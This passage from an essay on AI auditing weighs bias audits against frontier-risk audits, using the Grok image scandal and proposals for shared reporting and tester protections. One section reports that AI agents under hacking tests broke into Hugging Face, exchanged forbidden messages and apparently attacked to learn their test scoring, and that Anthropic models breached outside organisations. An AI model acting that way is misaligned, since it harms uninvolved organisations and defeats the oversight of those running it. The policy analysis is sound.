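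xAI doesn't appear to have published an independent audit of the image tool from before its release. Most of the audits that governments were requiring or planning wouldn't have helped. New York's bias auditors look at hiring. The catastrophic-risk laws in California, New York and Illinois cover mass deaths and huge damage to property, so millions of sexualised images would fall outside them. The January 2026 plan by Brundage and colleagues does include sexual images of children, but it was only a proposal. A mass harm to real people, caused by a frontier developer's product, fell between the two kinds of audit.

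A joint audit would probably have found that Grok would make sexual images of real people, since a tester with an ordinary account and a photograph of a consenting colleague could have discovered this within an hour. Testing whether Grok would make sexual images of children is much harder, because in many countries creating or keeping such an image is a crime whatever the reason. A company's promise not to sue can't protect a tester from prosecution. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only one included any guidance on what to do with this material. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues had also warned that fear of repercussions might lead researchers to test a model's text and avoid its more provocative images. Governments could make it legal for approved testers to check whether models produce sexual images of children, which would help whether people class the harm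 as "safety" or "ethics".

But an audit might not have changed what xAI did. The company kept the tool running for days after the images became a public scandal, so ignorance can't have been its only problem. Better access wouldn't have given an auditor the power to keep Grok's image tool off X. In the 2022 survey, 65% of the auditors who answered said they lacked a commitment from the companies they audited to fix problems within a set time.

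### Agents that broke into real organisations

Critics who had called frontier risks imaginary lost part of their argument in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages that they weren't supposed to be able to send, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scoring them.

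Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found something similar. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations since April during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Harmful code from one model ran on 15 systems.

These harms, such as an AI breaking into a company's systems, had already happened to identifiable victims. They were present-day harms in the ordinary sense, even though frontier evaluators investigated them. Anyone who still calls frontier auditing a distraction has to explain why such a company matters less than other victims.

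The intrusions don't settle the rest of the dispute. Nobody died, and breaking into a company is far from causing human extinction. The agents were also in a test that asked them to hack, so they didn't start with a plan of their own. Someone can accept every fact about these incidents and still think an AI takeover is very unlikely, but that view is no longer a reason to dismiss the hacking tests.

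The damage came from the tests themselves, which is awkward for frontier auditing. If OpenAI and Anthropic had not tested how well their models could hack, these organisations might not have been harmed. That is a reason to audit how companies run their tests, but not a good reason to stop testing, because the models would still have had the ability and somebody else would have discovered it. A governance auditor could check who is watching the agents and who can switch them off. Hugging Face needed protection from OpenAI's tests just as a job applicant needs protection from an employer's software, since neither had agreed to take part.

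A shared reporting system would help here too. Hugging Face, where one of *FLARE-AI*'s lead authors works, disclosed the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. If every developer had to report such incidents to a common database, Anthropic's evaluators might have checked their own tests sooner.

### What auditors can share and what they can't

Much of the time an audit takes is spent before the first test, while the two sides agree on a contract, arrange confidentiality and set up access to the model. Suppose this takes 30 days, the hacking tests take 20 and the bias tests take 5. Two separate audits would take 50 and 35 days, or 85 in total, while a joint audit would take 55. Adding the bias tests to the frontier audit would take 5 extra days, compared with 35 for a separate bias audit, so an official who had already commissioned the frontier audit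 would have little excuse for leaving them out.

If the developer releases the model after 50 days, the auditor has to drop either the bias tests or a quarter of the hacking tests. Sharing the preparation means that much less testing has to be dropped, but the auditor still has to choose. A separate bias team working at the same time would allow both sets of tests to be finished before the release, provided that somebody pays for it and the developer gives both teams access.

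It is easiest to share things that one auditor can use without leaving less for the next. A law that protects honest testers from lawsuits protects a thousand of them as well as one. The same is true of good records about training data, a common form for reporting flaws, and rules that stop a company from choosing a friendly auditor. People on both sides could campaign for these together even if they disagree about whether AI might kill everyone.

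Specialists' time is different, because an afternoon spent on one test can't be spent on the other. An auditor also can't use one pass mark for everything. If a model does well on the hacking test and badly on the paired CVs, an average score would hide the problem from an employer about to screen applicants with that model. The auditor would have to report the results separately, and someone with the authority to delay the release would have to decide whether either result is bad enough to justify it.

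Companies will usually make that decision in their own favour if the law lets them. Bias tests need few resources, so a legislature could require them without taking much from the search for dangerous capabilities. But the legislature would have to write them into the auditor's mandate, because giving auditors a shared secure room doesn't require them to look for discrimination.
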